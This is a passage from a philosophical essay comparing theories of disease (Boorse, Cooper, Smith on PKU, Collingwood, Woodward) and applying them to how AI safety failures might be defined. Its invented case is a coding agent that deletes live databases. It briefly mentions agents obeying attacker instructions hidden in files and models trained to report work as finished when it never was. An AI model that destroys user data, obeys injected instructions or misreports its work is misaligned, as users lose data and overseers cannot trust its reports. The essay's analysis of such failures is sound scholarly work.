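Wakefield thinks Boorse confuses a diseased part with a diseased person. A dead cell no longer works, but the person it belongs to may be healthy.

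In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) rejects all ten counterexamples he counts in Wakefield's paper. He says that some, such as reversed organs, are not dysfunctions, and that medicine does classify others as disorders, such as latent HIV infection and the condition of Typhoid Mary, a cook who spread typhoid without falling ill herself. He also denies that medicine separates diseased parts from diseased people, since anyone with a diseased pancreas has pancreatic disease. Dermatologists use the name "athlete's foot" whether or not the patient has noticed the infection.

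Boorse suggests that some of the disagreement comes from using the same words in two ways. Pathologists identify emphysema by damage to the air spaces in the lungs, and by that standard as much as half the population has it. A survey that counted people whose doctors had told them they had it found 1.8 per cent. He thinks the survey measured emphysema with symptoms. He prefers the pathologists' usage, under which nobody is perfectly healthy.

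Boorse's examples are good evidence that doctors recognise diseases that are not yet doing noticeable harm. Wakefield's harm condition would also exclude some harmless entries in official lists. Schramme points out that the World Health Organization's classification includes benign skin tags and protruding ears. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* reports another complaint, that the same condition could be a disorder in one society and not in another because the two disagree about what is harmful.

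Much of this argument concerns what doctors mean by their words and has little bearing on AI, but the structure of Wakefield's analysis applies. He begins with a dysfunction and asks whether it does harm, much as someone applying the harm criterion would with a failure. However, he counts only harm to the individual with the dysfunction. A faulty model harms other people, so an AI version would have to count harm to others. If the medical version did too, Typhoid Mary would be a clear case of disorder rather than a possible counterexample.

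A recent proposal is meant to exclude trivial dysfunctions without mentioning harm. It defines diseases as "domino dysfunctions", which are failures in one part of the body that make other parts fail or deprive them of the supplies or signals they need. By this definition, one dead cell in a healthy body is not a disease, because nothing else goes wrong as a result. A single failed kidney isn't one either if the other can do the work.

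The proposal, which defines functions by natural selection, also distinguishes a dysfunction from a *mismatch* with the environment. A gosling that hatches beside a fox may become attached to the fox. Its attachment mechanism is working as it evolved to work, but the first large moving object nearby is not its mother.

The same test would remove many small faults from a list of AI failures, such as a misspelt comment that affects no other code. But it applies only to damage inside the system, and much of what people fear from AI happens outside it. A chatbot can recommend a fatal dose of a medicine without causing any other part of the software to fail.

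### When everyone has the same fault

If disease means falling below the norm, it is hard to count a condition that nearly everyone has as a disease. Boorse mentions tooth decay, hardening of the arteries, lung irritation, and enlarged prostates in old men.

He thinks the theory counts most tooth decay as disease, because it requires each part to work normally in its own place. Nearly everyone may have some decay, but if a particular molar is sound in most people, a decayed one is below the norm. This reply fails only when everyone has the same fault in the same place, as when polluted air irritates everyone's lungs throughout.

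To deal with pollution, Boorse tentatively adds a clause to the definition saying that a limitation on functional ability "caused by environmental agents" is also a disease, even if everyone has it. He reasons that a species' own nature determines what is normal for it, so biologists should discount the damage done by its surroundings. The clause relies on a distinction between internal and external causes, which he accepts is a matter of degree.

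### What counts as normal for a model?

The norm for an AI model depends on whether one compares it with its own earlier versions, models of similar size, every current model, or people who do the same work. Human beings make a good reference class because the design of a species hardly changes except over evolutionary time. Boorse describes diseases as failures to reach a level that the rest of the species has held for millennia. But developers replace their models within months, so a model can fall below the norm merely because its rivals improved.

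Kingma's objection is more serious here than in medicine, because doctors have a settled practice of comparing patients by age and sex, and AI developers have no equivalent. A developer that compared its agent only with agents that had no safety training would be like a doctor who compared a drinker's liver only with other drinkers' livers.

Comparing models with people would avoid this but depart from Boorse's theory. People see worse in the dark than cats do, but he does not call everyone night-blind, because cats have a different design. By the same reasoning, a model is not faulty merely because a competent engineer does better. A customer who replaces an engineer with an agent still has good reason to compare the two.

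Small reference classes also limit how far any member can lie from the average. Suppose that in 100 runs each, four agents never delete a live database and a fifth always does. The average is 20 deletions and the standard deviation is 40, so the fifth agent lies 2 standard deviations from the average. No member of a group of five can lie further out. A rule that a model is faulty if it is more than 2 standard deviations worse than average could therefore never apply to any of them, however dangerous it was. Kaya and colleagues' database tests involved only six models.

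A theory of this kind also has to say what a model is *for*. There are at least three places to look:

Leveson defines failure in terms of a system's expected function, which engineers normally write down in a specification. Using the specification is practical, but it records what somebody wanted, so the theory would no longer rely on facts alone. Specifications also leave things out. If nobody wrote that the agent must preserve the live database, deleting it may not count as a dysfunction.

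Wakefield defines an organ's function by the effects for which it was naturally selected, and one could likewise define a model's function as whatever its training rewarded. What training rewarded is a matter of fact, but training can reward the wrong thing. If the people or programs that grade a model give higher scores to confident reports of success, the model may learn to claim that it has finished work it never did. On this account, the model is functioning properly when it makes that false claim.

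For Boorse, a part's function is what it typically contributes to the organism. A model's function would then be what it typically contributes to the service or business that uses it. This fits a coding agent fairly well. But if most customers of a text generator used it to write spam, writing spam would become its function, and refusing to do so would be a dysfunction.

Specification seems the best of these accounts, if it includes what any competent user would take for granted. People can then see the values and dispute them. The other two rely on facts about training or use, but those facts matter only if the model was trained well and people use it well.

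Most models, like Boorse's organisms, have more than one goal. *Survival, Reproduction, and Functional Efficiency* (2022) examines how to measure a trait's combined effect on survival and reproduction. If researchers use biological fitness, hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome does not count as a disorder, but it is unclear how any other measure could combine the two effects without relying on values. Similarly, the database agent should tidy the test data and leave everything else alone. An agent that does nothing meets the second goal but fails the first, and no fact about agents determines how much untidiness we should accept to avoid one deleted database.

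Boorse's focus on parts is even harder to apply to AI. Physiologists know what a healthy adrenal gland does, but engineers have no comparable knowledge of a large model's components. They mostly judge a model by its outputs, and a model that lacks an ability may get the same test score as one that has it but fails to use it.

### A fault that every model shares

Suppose every current model sometimes obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a file. On a purely statistical criterion, a model that does this about as often as the others is normal. This is hard to accept, because if every brand of lift occasionally fell, engineers would conclude that they were all faulty.

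Boorse's treatment of tooth decay helps when every model makes serious mistakes but on different tasks. Most models will then succeed at any given task, so a model that fails at it is below the norm. The treatment doesn't help when all the models fail at the same task, which is likely if their developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

His clause about the environment looks more promising, since an attacker's instruction comes from outside the model, as pollution comes from outside an organism. But applying the clause requires deciding what counts as a model's environment. Biologists can at least try to separate an organism's inherited nature from what later happened to it, whereas a model acquires nearly all its abilities and habits in training. If training counts as part of the environment, almost every limitation of a model becomes a failure, including ordinary lack of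 ability. If it doesn't, a fault that all models learned from similar data still counts as normal.

In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kingma points out that a liver damaged by a paracetamol overdose is behaving as livers do after an overdose. If the norm depends on the situation, the damaged liver seems healthy. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's reply suggests a different test, which is whether the person has lost a normal ability. The poisoned person has, because she would digest a large, poison-free meal much worse than someone who had not taken the overdose.

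This reply restores the right verdict on the liver but gives the wrong one on the agent. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction is behaving as agents do in that situation, and without the instruction it usually works as well as before, so by Hausman's test it has lost nothing. The weakness shows only when the instruction is present, and every other model has the same weakness in that situation.

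### The deleted database again

The agent in the invented case made 40 deletions in 10,000 runs, and comparable agents made 35 to 45, so it is typical of its class. The differences between the agents may be due to chance. If they all had the same underlying rate of 0.4 per cent, their counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.004\times0.996}$, or about 6, so counts between 35 and 45 would be unremarkable. By the statistical criterion, nothing is wrong with this agent, although ten users have permanently lost their data.

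One could instead compare the agent's runs with one another. The database survives in 9,960 of them, so a deletion is among the worst 0.4 per cent of outcomes and counts as a failure by this standard. This works only because deletions are rare. If the agent deleted the database in 9,960 runs, deletion would be typical and would no longer count as a failure. Boorse would not compare runs in any case, because his theory concerns what a part is able to do rather than how it performs on one occasion.

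Whether an agent counts as faulty can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose that next year's agents delete the database in 5 of 10,000 runs. The old agent's 40 deletions would then be eight times the norm, and it would count as faulty because other agents improved. If the new agents instead deleted the database in 400 runs, the old one would look unusually safe.

Schramme's criterion gives a more plausible answer. The user's application needs its data, as the body needs blood, and an agent that deletes the data stops everything that depends on it. On this view, all the comparable agents have the same fault, however typical it is. Someone must still decide whether 40 deletions in 10,000 runs are too many, and that depends on what the application's users need and can tolerate, not on the average agent's record.

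Some deletions may also result from a mismatch, caused more by the agent's surroundings than by the agent. On Valkey, Kaya and colleagues' agents wiped live data in the starting database. If an agent had learned to work with a layout in which the starting database is safe to clear, it would be mismatched with its surroundings, like the gosling beside the fox. The statistical criterion can't detect this, because agents with the same habits would all make the same mistake.

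Comparison with a norm is more useful for detecting changes. If a new version of the agent deletes the database in 400 runs, up from 40 with the old version, the developer has good reason to hold the release and investigate, even if backups have so far prevented any loss.

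## What happens to the classification of a disease when treatment becomes possible?

On Boorse's theory, whether a condition is a disease does not depend on whether anyone can treat it. Cooper (2002), in *Disease*, makes treatment part of the definition. She thinks no biological account can succeed, since people use the word "disease" for conditions that matter to them because of pain, disfigurement or disability.

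### Cooper's three conditions

On her account, a condition is a disease if it is bad for the person who has it, the person is unlucky to have it, and medicine could potentially treat it. Ginger hair fails the first test because it is unusual but not bad. Teething fails the second because it is unpleasant but normal. Financial trouble may pass the first two, but doctors cannot treat it.

Cooper judges whether a condition is bad for each person separately, so the same condition can be a disease in one person and not in another. She compares diseases to weeds, since a daisy is a weed only in a garden where nobody wants it. Sterility is a disease in someone who wants children, but not in someone who chose to be sterilised.

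Cooper uses "unlucky" to mean, roughly, worse off than most people of the same age and sex. This standard is more flexible than a statistical norm. If a nuclear war killed everyone except the inhabitants of a remote leper colony, leprosy would become statistically normal, but she would still call the survivors unlucky to have it. People with tooth decay also count as unlucky, because there is good reason to think that everyone could be free of it.

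The first two conditions determine whether someone has a problem, and the third determines whether the problem is medical. Cooper once thought that diseases needed a biological basis instead. She gave this up because a bad haircut has a biological basis, while an irrational phobia might look exactly like a reasonable fear to a neuroscientist. She defines medicine roughly as what doctors and other medical staff do, because defining it as the treatment of disease would make her account circular. Amphetamines are therefore a medical treatment when they come from a doctor but not when they come from a drug dealer. She accepts that this leaves borderline cases, such as speech therapy for a stutter.

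### What "potentially" has to mean

Cooper counts a condition as a disease only if there is reasonable hope that a medical treatment might become available. The treatment doesn't have to exist yet, since that would rule out incurable diseases. But it has to be more than conceivable, or almost any misfortune might qualify. Debt might count as a disease, for example, because a sufficiently advanced drug could presumably make people feel better about owing money.

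Whether people can reasonably hope for a treatment depends on what they know, so the list of diseases can change when medicine advances. Cooper's example is social anxiety disorder. Nobody expected shyness to be medically treatable until the drug paroxetine came along, and people then began to think of the disorder as a disease. It isn't clear whether the discovery made it a disease or showed that it had been one all along. Cooper says that the drug proved people wrong, which suggests the latter. But if nobody had reason to hope for a treatment beforehand, by her definition it was not yet a disease.

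Cooper adds that treatment must be socially acceptable as well as technically possible. In the 1970s psychiatrists commonly regarded people who were unhappy about being homosexual as ill, and therapists tried to change their orientation. Cooper says this condition stopped being a disease as such therapy became unacceptable. Her conclusion is welcome, but it depends on attitudes to the therapy, so the condition would become a disease again if those attitudes changed back. Her own account offers a better reason, because it requires a disease to be bad in itself, and much of the unhappiness surely came from other people's hostility.

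Cooper raises unwanted pregnancy as a possible counterexample. A woman who becomes pregnant despite using contraception may be worse off, she is unlucky, and doctors can end the pregnancy, so she meets all three conditions. Cooper accepts that unwanted pregnancy may therefore be a disorder, and suggests that people's intuitions have not yet adjusted to contraception and changing attitudes to abortion. But the same reply could defend almost any definition against almost any counterexample.

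Cooper's account has more trouble with a disease that turns out to be untreatable. If researchers proved that no treatment could ever work against some fatal brain disease, it would stop being a disease on her account, although the patients would be no better off. She could count the relief of symptoms as treatment, but then grief might also be a disease, since it is bad, often a matter of bad luck, and has symptoms that doctors can relieve.

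According to Kukla, pancreatic cancer is a disease from every stakeholder's point of view, while whether infertility, deafness or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder is a disease depends irreducibly on context. A new treatment could reasonably influence how people classify these contested conditions. It is much less plausible that losing a treatment could stop pancreatic cancer from being a disease.

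### A disease that needs both a gene and a diet

Treatment also affects what kind of disease people consider a condition to be. The usual example is phenylketonuria (PKU). People with PKU lack an enzyme that processes phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food, so it builds up in the body and causes intellectual disability. According to a National Academies Press publication, PKU occurs in about one in 12,000 to 15,000 people, all of whom have two faulty copies of the gene for this enzyme. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents the damage.

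The damage therefore requires both the faulty genes and ordinary food. But *Unifying diseases from a genetic point of view* (Darrason, 2013) recalls that PKU was a model example of a genetic disease in the 1960s. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) explains why. Almost everyone eats plenty of phenylalanine and few people have the faulty genes, so genes account for virtually all the variation in who develops PKU. Doctors nevertheless treat it by changing the diet, because they can't practically change the genes.

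Hesslow (1984), in *What is a Genetic Disease?*, points out that lactose intolerance has the same structure. A genetic defect leaves someone without an enzyme, and a substance in food, this time the lactose in milk, accumulates and does harm. In his comparison, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, lactose intolerance counts as genetic in northern Europe, where most people consume milk products and few lack the enzyme, and as environmental in African populations where few people consume milk and many lack the enzyme.

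Hesslow's underlying idea is that explaining why something has a property always means comparing it with things that lack it. When a northern European feels ill after drinking milk, the healthy neighbours drink milk too, so the difference is genetic. Where most people lack the enzyme that digests lactose, the difference is that the person who feels ill drank milk.

### Three approaches to "genetic"

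An account of genetic disease has to explain what makes genes the *main* cause of a disease, not just one of its causes. Smith points out that genes contribute even to lead poisoning, because some people's bodies deal with lead more efficiently than others'.

In 2004, the philosopher David Magnus distinguished three competing concepts of genetic disease, each tied to a different approach to causation. Philosophers have looked for a gene that is sufficient for the disease, a gene that explains differences within a population, or a gene that doctors can usefully manipulate. Magnus found none of the three concepts really acceptable and settled on a definition drawn from medical usage.

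Wulff (1984), in *Comments on Hesslow's 'What is a Genetic Disease?'*, takes the first approach. He agrees with Hesslow that the importance of a cause depends on which background conditions one takes for granted, but he objects to the impression that calling a disease "genetic" is simply a matter of choice. He argues that a disease is genetic in the strongest sense when a genetic abnormality is necessary and sufficient for it regardless of the environment. His example is Klinefelter's syndrome, which affects males with one or more extra X chromosomes. It seems very unlikely that any change in their surroundings could prevent it.

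PKU fails Wulff's test because the genes do no damage to someone on the special diet. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's version requires only that the gene be sufficient to cause the disease in all *known* environments, so the classification depends on the state of medical knowledge. By his test, PKU was strongly genetic until someone learned that the genes were harmless on that diet.

### Smith's epidemiological criterion

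Smith takes the second approach, on which a gene must make most of its carriers ill and cause most cases of the disease. Two fractions measure this:

$$\text{attributable risk}=\frac{\text{people ill because of the gene}}{\text{all people with the gene}}$$

$$\text{population etiologic fraction}=\frac{\text{people ill because of the gene}}{\text{all people with the disease}}$$

A disease is genetic in a given population when both exceed 50 per cent. In Smith's main example, 1,000 of 10,000 people have a gene, and 800 of them are ill. Of the 9,000 without the gene, 450 (5 per cent) are also ill, so some of the 800 would presumably have fallen ill anyway. Smith subtracts 5 per cent of the 800, which leaves 760 people whose illness is due to the gene. The more usual method is to subtract 5 per cent of all 1,000 people with the gene, which leaves 750, but the classification would be the same.

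Smith's other two examples each fail one of the tests:

| Example | People with the gene | Ill because of it | All people ill | Attributable risk | Population etiologic fraction | Genetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1,000 | 760 | 1,250 | 76% | 61% | Yes |
| Gene that makes under half its carriers ill | 2,150 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 47% | 56% | No |
| Disease with many other causes | 1,000 | 710 | 2,800 | 71% | 25% | No |

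We seldom have such complete figures for real diseases. In cystic fibrosis, mutations in one gene probably account for nearly every case, but nobody knows how many healthy people have the same mutations, because doctors mostly test people who are sick. Smith regards cystic fibrosis as probably genetic but doesn't reach a firm conclusion.

The answer also depends on what "having the gene" means. Smith's test classes PKU as genetic, as expected, only if the phrase means having two faulty copies of the PKU gene. If one person in 12,000 has two faulty copies, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, the faulty version makes up $\sqrt{1/12{,}000}$, or about 0.9 per cent, of all copies in the population, and about one person in 55 has a single faulty copy. These people do not have PKU, and they outnumber those who do by more than 200 to one. If "having the gene" meant having at least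 one faulty copy, the attributable risk would therefore be under half of one per cent, and the test would class PKU as not genetic.

Identifying a disease's main cause also requires choosing a population. Smith thinks this choice is practical and depends on the audience, but insists on stating it. The main cause can change over time even within one country. Before modern public health measures, nearly everyone in the West was exposed to the tuberculosis bacterium, so differences in immunity best explained who fell ill. Today people tend to cite exposure instead.

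### One disease in two populations

An invented example shows how the criterion can select either the gene or the diet. Everyone who has the genes for a PKU-like disease and eats ordinary food becomes ill, and nobody else does. Each population contains 10,000 people:

| | Population A, ordinary diet | Population A, special diet | Population B, ordinary diet | Population B, special diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
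| With the genes | 99 (all ill) | 1 | 99 (all ill) | 9,801 |
| Without the genes | 9,801 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

In population A, 99 of the 100 people with the genes are ill, compared with 99 of the 9,900 who eat ordinary food. The attributable risk is 99 per cent for the genes and 1 per cent for the diet, so the disease is classed as genetic. In population B these figures are reversed, so the disease is classed as dietary. The biology and the number of patients are the same in both populations. PKU resembles the disease in population A. Where few people drink milk, lactose intolerance resembles the disease in population B.

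The population etiologic fraction, the share of cases that would be prevented by removing a cause, is 100 per cent for both the genes and the diet, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Because the two fractions add up to 200 per cent, they can't be portions of responsibility. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a related point about nature and nurture in 1974, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A trait can be divided between genes and environment only if their effects add together, and here neither the genes nor the diet causes the disease without the other.

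The classification therefore depends entirely on the attributable risk. For the genes, this is the share of people with the genes who eat ordinary food, so whether the disease is genetic depends on how common that diet is. If 60 per cent of people had the genes, and 60 per cent of each group ate ordinary food, both attributable risks would be 60 per cent and the disease would be both genetic and dietary. If both figures were 40 per cent, it would be neither. Smith expects many diseases to fit no category, so the second result is tolerable, but in the first case the test fails to pick a main cause.

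### When the diet arrives

On a simple manipulability criterion, PKU became a dietary disease once the special diet existed, because changing what people eat is the best way to control it. Before then, doctors could not usefully change either the genes or the diet, so in practice PKU was neither genetic nor dietary. Discovering the diet changed PKU's classification without changing how the disease causes damage.

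Smith uses PKU as part of a broader case against manipulability. One problem is that patients can disagree about which treatment is "best". Suppose patients with cystic fibrosis could choose between an expensive, risky gene therapy and a cheap inhaler that works only temporarily. Under the manipulability criterion, the disease would be genetic for those who preferred the gene therapy but not for those who preferred the inhaler.

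It is also unclear whether the manipulation must be possible in practice or only in principle. When Smith wrote in 2001, no gene therapy had succeeded in a clinical trial, so by the practical standard no disease was genetic. Each successful therapy would make another disease genetic, but it is odd for the approval of a treatment to change a disease's classification. If the manipulation need only be possible in principle, every disease would be both genetic and environmental, because sufficiently advanced doctors could control any disease through either genes or the environment.

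Treatment can also change a disease's classification under the epidemiological criterion. Suppose doctors in population A test every newborn and put 95 of the 100 people with the genes on the special diet, so only five become ill. The genes still account for every case, but their attributable risk has fallen from 99 per cent to 5 per cent. For ordinary food the figure is about 0.05 per cent. By Smith's test, the disease is now neither genetic nor dietary.

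Choosing a narrower population would restore an answer, but the answer would depend on the population chosen. Among people who eat ordinary food, the five with the genes are ill and the rest are not, so the disease is genetic. Among people with the genes, the five on ordinary food are ill and the 95 on the special diet are not, so the disease is dietary. Smith's rules allow either choice as long as one states it.

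All but the strictest of these approaches would therefore reclassify PKU at some stage:

| Test | Nobody knows of the diet | Few of those who need it use it | Nearly all of those who need it use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes sufficient in every environment (Wulff) | Not strongly genetic | Not strongly genetic | Not strongly genetic |
| Genes sufficient in every known environment (Kitcher) | Strongly genetic | Not strongly genetic | Not strongly genetic |
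| Epidemiological, whole population (Smith) | Genetic | Genetic | Neither |
| Manipulability in practice | Neither | Dietary | Dietary |

### Does PKU refute the manipulability criterion?

PKU does refute the criterion as an account of why some children develop the disease and others don't. Ordinary food doesn't explain why one child has PKU and the neighbours' child doesn't, because both children eat it and the difference between them is genetic.

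A doctor treating a newborn with the genes for PKU needs to know what to change. For that purpose, the right answer is diet, and knowing that genes explain nearly all the variation doesn't help. Pearce and Vandenbroucke distinguish explanatory and interventionist notions of causation. They cite Glymour and Glymour, who find the interventionist notion useful for designing policies and the explanatory one often useful for identifying problems. Glymour and Glymour also warn against forcing explanations into the interventionist framework. PKU illustrates why, because its explanation is genetic even though its treatment is dietary.

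Using the answer to one of these questions to answer the other can lead to serious mistakes. Wulff warns that a clinician who looks only at the genetic factor may miss a chance to prevent or cure a disease by removing an environmental factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry likewise calls it fallacious to treat the label "genetic" as a reason to direct research and treatment at the genome.

The philosopher Lisa Gannett argues that people single out genes as causes partly because they increasingly see genes as easier to manipulate than other factors. If she is right, ideas about treatment influence which explanations of a disease people prefer, even when they think they are only describing causes.

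Smith's objection about patients' preferences is also much weaker if manipulability is a guide to treatment. The choice of treatment for cystic fibrosis can reasonably depend on whether a patient likes inhalers, although it would be strange for the cause of the disease to depend on that. The criterion would also be less vague if it were based on which interventions are available, and to whom, instead of which is best.

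Darrason doubts that the concept of genetic disease is worth keeping. "Inherited disease" is more useful for genetic testing and counselling, and "rare disease" for deciding which conditions need special funding. The label "genetic" does not even identify the diseases that gene therapy should target. *Geneticization in the genomic era*, a 2026 review of the ethical, clinical and social effects of genetic explanations, reports a similar worry, that the label may come to apply to everything. These are good reasons to prefer a more specific term where one exists. However, patients and researchers will still ask what mainly causes a disease, so dropping the word would not remove the need to choose among causes.

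### Rights, model versions and the deleted database

A database deletion also requires both an agent that will delete live data and an account that allows it. In a simplified example, a coding agent has 10,000 deployments, some using an older version of the model and the rest a newer one. Within a year, the older version deletes the live database wherever it has deletion rights, and the newer version never does.

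The numbers from populations A and B then apply directly, with the older version in place of the genes and deletion rights in place of ordinary food:

| | Deployments with the older version | Share of these with a deletion | Deployments with deletion rights | Share of these with a deletion | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 99% | 9,900 | 1% | Model version |
| Group B | 9,900 | 1% | 100 | 99% | Deletion rights |

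In group A, nearly every deployer grants deletion rights, so the model version explains which databases were deleted. Deletion rights explain it in group B, where nearly every deployer uses the older version. In either group, though, replacing the older version or removing the rights would have prevented all 99 deletions. The main cause by this criterion is therefore not necessarily the only thing worth changing, or the easiest to change.

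Each party can also choose a population that gives it a convenient answer. A developer can compare customers who all use the older version and find that only those who granted deletion rights lost data. A customer can compare deployments that all grant deletion rights and find that only the older version deleted anything. Both calculations would be correct, but Smith's rule that people must state their population at least lets others see what each party held constant.

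The criterion works less well for single runs. In the original invented case, one agent deletes the live database in 40 of 10,000 runs. No factor present in every run can have an attributable risk above 0.4 per cent, far below Smith's threshold. The same threshold would rule out smoking as the main cause of lung cancer, because most smokers never develop it. For rare failures, comparing failure rates with and without a factor makes more sense than requiring that the factor usually leads to failure.

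Those 10,000 runs also share one agent and one set of permissions, so neither can explain why only some runs ended in a deletion. This is why Smith requires a population to contain variation. If users worded their requests differently, and the deletions mostly followed the vaguer requests, wording would best explain the difference. But clearer instructions would still prevent fewer deletions than more training or removing deletion rights.

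A classification can also change the pattern of failures it describes. Koiv (2023) gives a hypothetical example about obesity. People tend to be fatalistic about traits they believe to be genetic, so if researchers call obesity genetic, obese people may change their behaviour in a way that makes genes a larger cause of obesity in that population. Deployers might react similarly if they heard that deletions were the model's fault. If every deployer in group B then granted its agents deletion rights, there would be 9,900 deletions instead of 99, and the model version would be the only difference between the deployments that lost data and those that did not.

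## What does it mean to define a safety failure by what developers can change?

Smith objected that the manipulability criterion for genetic disease was too vague. A version for AI safety failures can be more precise if it specifies who would act, when, at what cost and to what effect. It also has to distinguish safety failures from other failures that developers can fix, such as spelling mistakes.

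### Collingwood's car accident

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that, in practical matters, what a person calls the cause of an event is the condition that person can produce or prevent. He describes a car that skids on a corner, hits the kerb and overturns. For the driver, the cause is cornering too fast, and the lesson is to drive more carefully. For the county surveyor, it is a defect in the surface or slope of the road, and for the manufacturer, it is a design that put the car's weight too high. Collingwood adds that "for a mere spectator there are no causes", because someone who can only watch cannot produce or prevent any of these conditions.

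The three answers are compatible because each identifies a cause that a different person can change. In the database case, the developer can address the lack of training, the deployer can restrict the agent's deletion rights, and the user can clarify the vague instructions.

Popa (2016) explains in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* that this is only one of three senses of "cause" that Collingwood distinguished. In the other two, one person causes another to act by giving him a motive, and one natural event causes another. Popa reads the three senses as kinds of explanation rather than theories of causation. That makes the principle easier to accept, because as a theory of causation it would imply that a bad road surface stops contributing to accidents whenever the council can't afford to repair it.

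In *Causal Control*, Ross defends a similar principle for medicine, arguing that people pick out the cause of a disease by the type of control it gives over the disease, which is partly an objective matter.

Kronfeldner objects that willingness to control a factor often influences which factor people call the cause more than ability does. In another of Collingwood's examples, a car with a loose cable stops on a hill, and people blame the cable because nobody can flatten a hill unaided. But people can level hills with machinery, and usually just don't want to. A developer might similarly be able to retrain its model, decide that this would cost too much, and describe the deletions as the deployer's problem. If each party's willingness to pay determined which interventions were available to it, a developer could avoid having safety failures by refusing to spend money, so somebody else has to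 set the limit on cost.

### Causes that nobody can control

The moon causes the tides, though nobody can move it. Examples like this have long embarrassed theories that tie causation to human action. James Woodward's *interventionist* theory, which he set out in 2003, deals with them by defining an intervention without mentioning people. Roughly, one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention on a factor $X$, made to test its effect on an outcome $Y$, must meet four conditions:

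1. It alone determines the value of $X$, overriding whatever normally would.
2. It does not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects $Y$ by another route.
4. It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those through which $X$ has its effect.

A drug trial without a placebo can violate the second condition, because taking a pill may make patients feel better even if the drug does nothing. A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it retrains its agent and announces the new version with a warning about deletions, and some deployers respond by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete. Deletions will fall, but the retraining may have caused only part of the drop.

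The four conditions don't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. It may even be physically impossible to change the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward argues that the moon still causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory of gravity to work out what would happen to them if the moon's pull were different.

A change that would prevent a failure may not be one the developer can make. Suppose an agent deletes databases because its training data contained thousands of careless scripts. If removing the scripts would have prevented the deletions, the scripts are a cause on Woodward's theory. But the developer may not have been able to find them, or to afford retraining the model without them. Besides a causal claim, a criterion based on what developers can do must specify who would make the change, when, and with what budget, which a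 theory of causation cannot determine.

Without that addition, the theory would also count far too many people as causes. It treats omissions as causes, so a gardener can cause a plant's death by not watering it, and so can every neighbour who could have watered it. The causes of a deleted database would likewise include the omissions of anyone who could have prevented the deletion, such as a rival company that knew about the problem and didn't warn anybody.

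### The criterion in full

A precise version of the manipulability criterion has to specify:

- a type of failure, $F$, such as deleting a live database while tidying test data;
- a party, $p$, and a time, $t$;
- the background conditions, $B$, such as the permissions that deployers normally grant;
- the set $A(p,t)$ of interventions that the party could carry out at that time;
- the cost of each intervention, $c(i)$, and the most that it may cost, $k$;
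- the minimum effect, $m$, that an intervention must have.

The effect of an intervention $i$ is the proportion of failures that it would prevent:

$$r_i=\frac{P(F\mid do(0),B)-P(F\mid do(i),B)}{P(F\mid do(0),B)}$$

Here $P$ is a probability, $do(i)$ means that someone carries out intervention $i$, and $do(0)$ means that no one intervenes. A failure of type $F$ is *preventable* by party $p$ at time $t$ if at least one intervention $i$ in $A(p,t)$ has $r_i\geq m$ and $c(i)\leq k$. Under the simplest form of the manipulability criterion, a failure is a safety failure if it was preventable by the developer.

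The *do* notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates making a change from observing a difference. Suppose users who already write clear instructions have only 10 deletions in 10,000 runs. They may also be careful people who keep their test data separate from their live data. If everyone else started writing clear instructions, deletions might fall from 40 to only 25, and the criterion uses 25.

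The formula measures an average. Woodward and Kendler (2023), in *Polygene Risk Scores*, recommend this kind of average for asking whether a genetic variant causes a trait in a population whose members differ. An average can hide the fact that a change prevents some failures and causes others. If more training reduces deletions from 40 to 8, it may have prevented 32 and caused none, or prevented 36 and caused 4 in runs that would otherwise have gone well. Either way, it prevented at least 32 of the original 40, so a user picked at random from those 40 would have had at least an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the deletion with more training.

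The developer doesn't need to know why the training works. As Woodward and Kendler point out, people knew that aspirin relieved headaches before anyone knew how.

If $t$ is the moment of judgement, every new safety technique will turn old failures into safety failures. It seems fairer to use the last moment at which the party could have acted before the failure occurred. New techniques would then affect only how later failures are classified, much as the special diet changed what doctors could do for children born after its discovery. But a developer that does no research will know of few interventions, so fewer of its failures would count as safety failures. $A(p,t)$ should therefore include whatever a reasonable developer would have known how to do, which again applies negligence law's standard of what was knowable.

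### Who could have prevented the deletions?

The invented database case already has figures for the effect of each change. The costs below are also invented and are per 10,000 runs. The developer's cost is a share of the bill for extra training, the user's is time spent writing, and the deployer's is the work of deleting test data by hand once the agent can no longer do it.

| Change | Party | Deletions | Proportion prevented | Cost |
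|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | – | – |
| More training | Developer | 8 | 80% | £300 |
| Clearer instructions | User | 25 | 37.5% | £100 |
| Removal of deletion rights | Deployer | 0 | 100% | £400 |

If an intervention must have an effect of at least 50 per cent and cost no more than £500, the developer and the deployer could have prevented the deletions, but the user could not. If the cost limit is lowered to £350, only the developer could have prevented them. If the limit is £250 and the minimum effect is 30 per cent, only the user could have. Each verdict is correct for its thresholds, and the facts about the agent are the same in all three cases.

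One way to set the cost limit is to compare the cost of each change with the damage it prevents. A quarter of the original deletions led to permanent loss. If that share stays the same, more training saves 8 databases for £300, or about £38 each. Removing deletion rights saves 10 at £40 each, and clearer instructions save an average of 3.75 at about £27 each. If losing a database costs its owner thousands of pounds, all three changes are worth making. If the data is trivial, perhaps none is. A sensible cost limit therefore depends on how bad the failure is, so the criterion still relies on harm even though it was meant to be an alternative to it.

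Choosing the minimum effect raises a similar issue. More training prevents 80 per cent of deletions, but that is only 0.32 percentage points of all runs. A threshold set in percentage points would exclude almost any rare failure, including catastrophic ones. If the threshold is proportional instead, halving a one-in-a-billion risk counts the same as halving a one-in-ten risk. Either kind of threshold also needs to account for the consequences of the failure.

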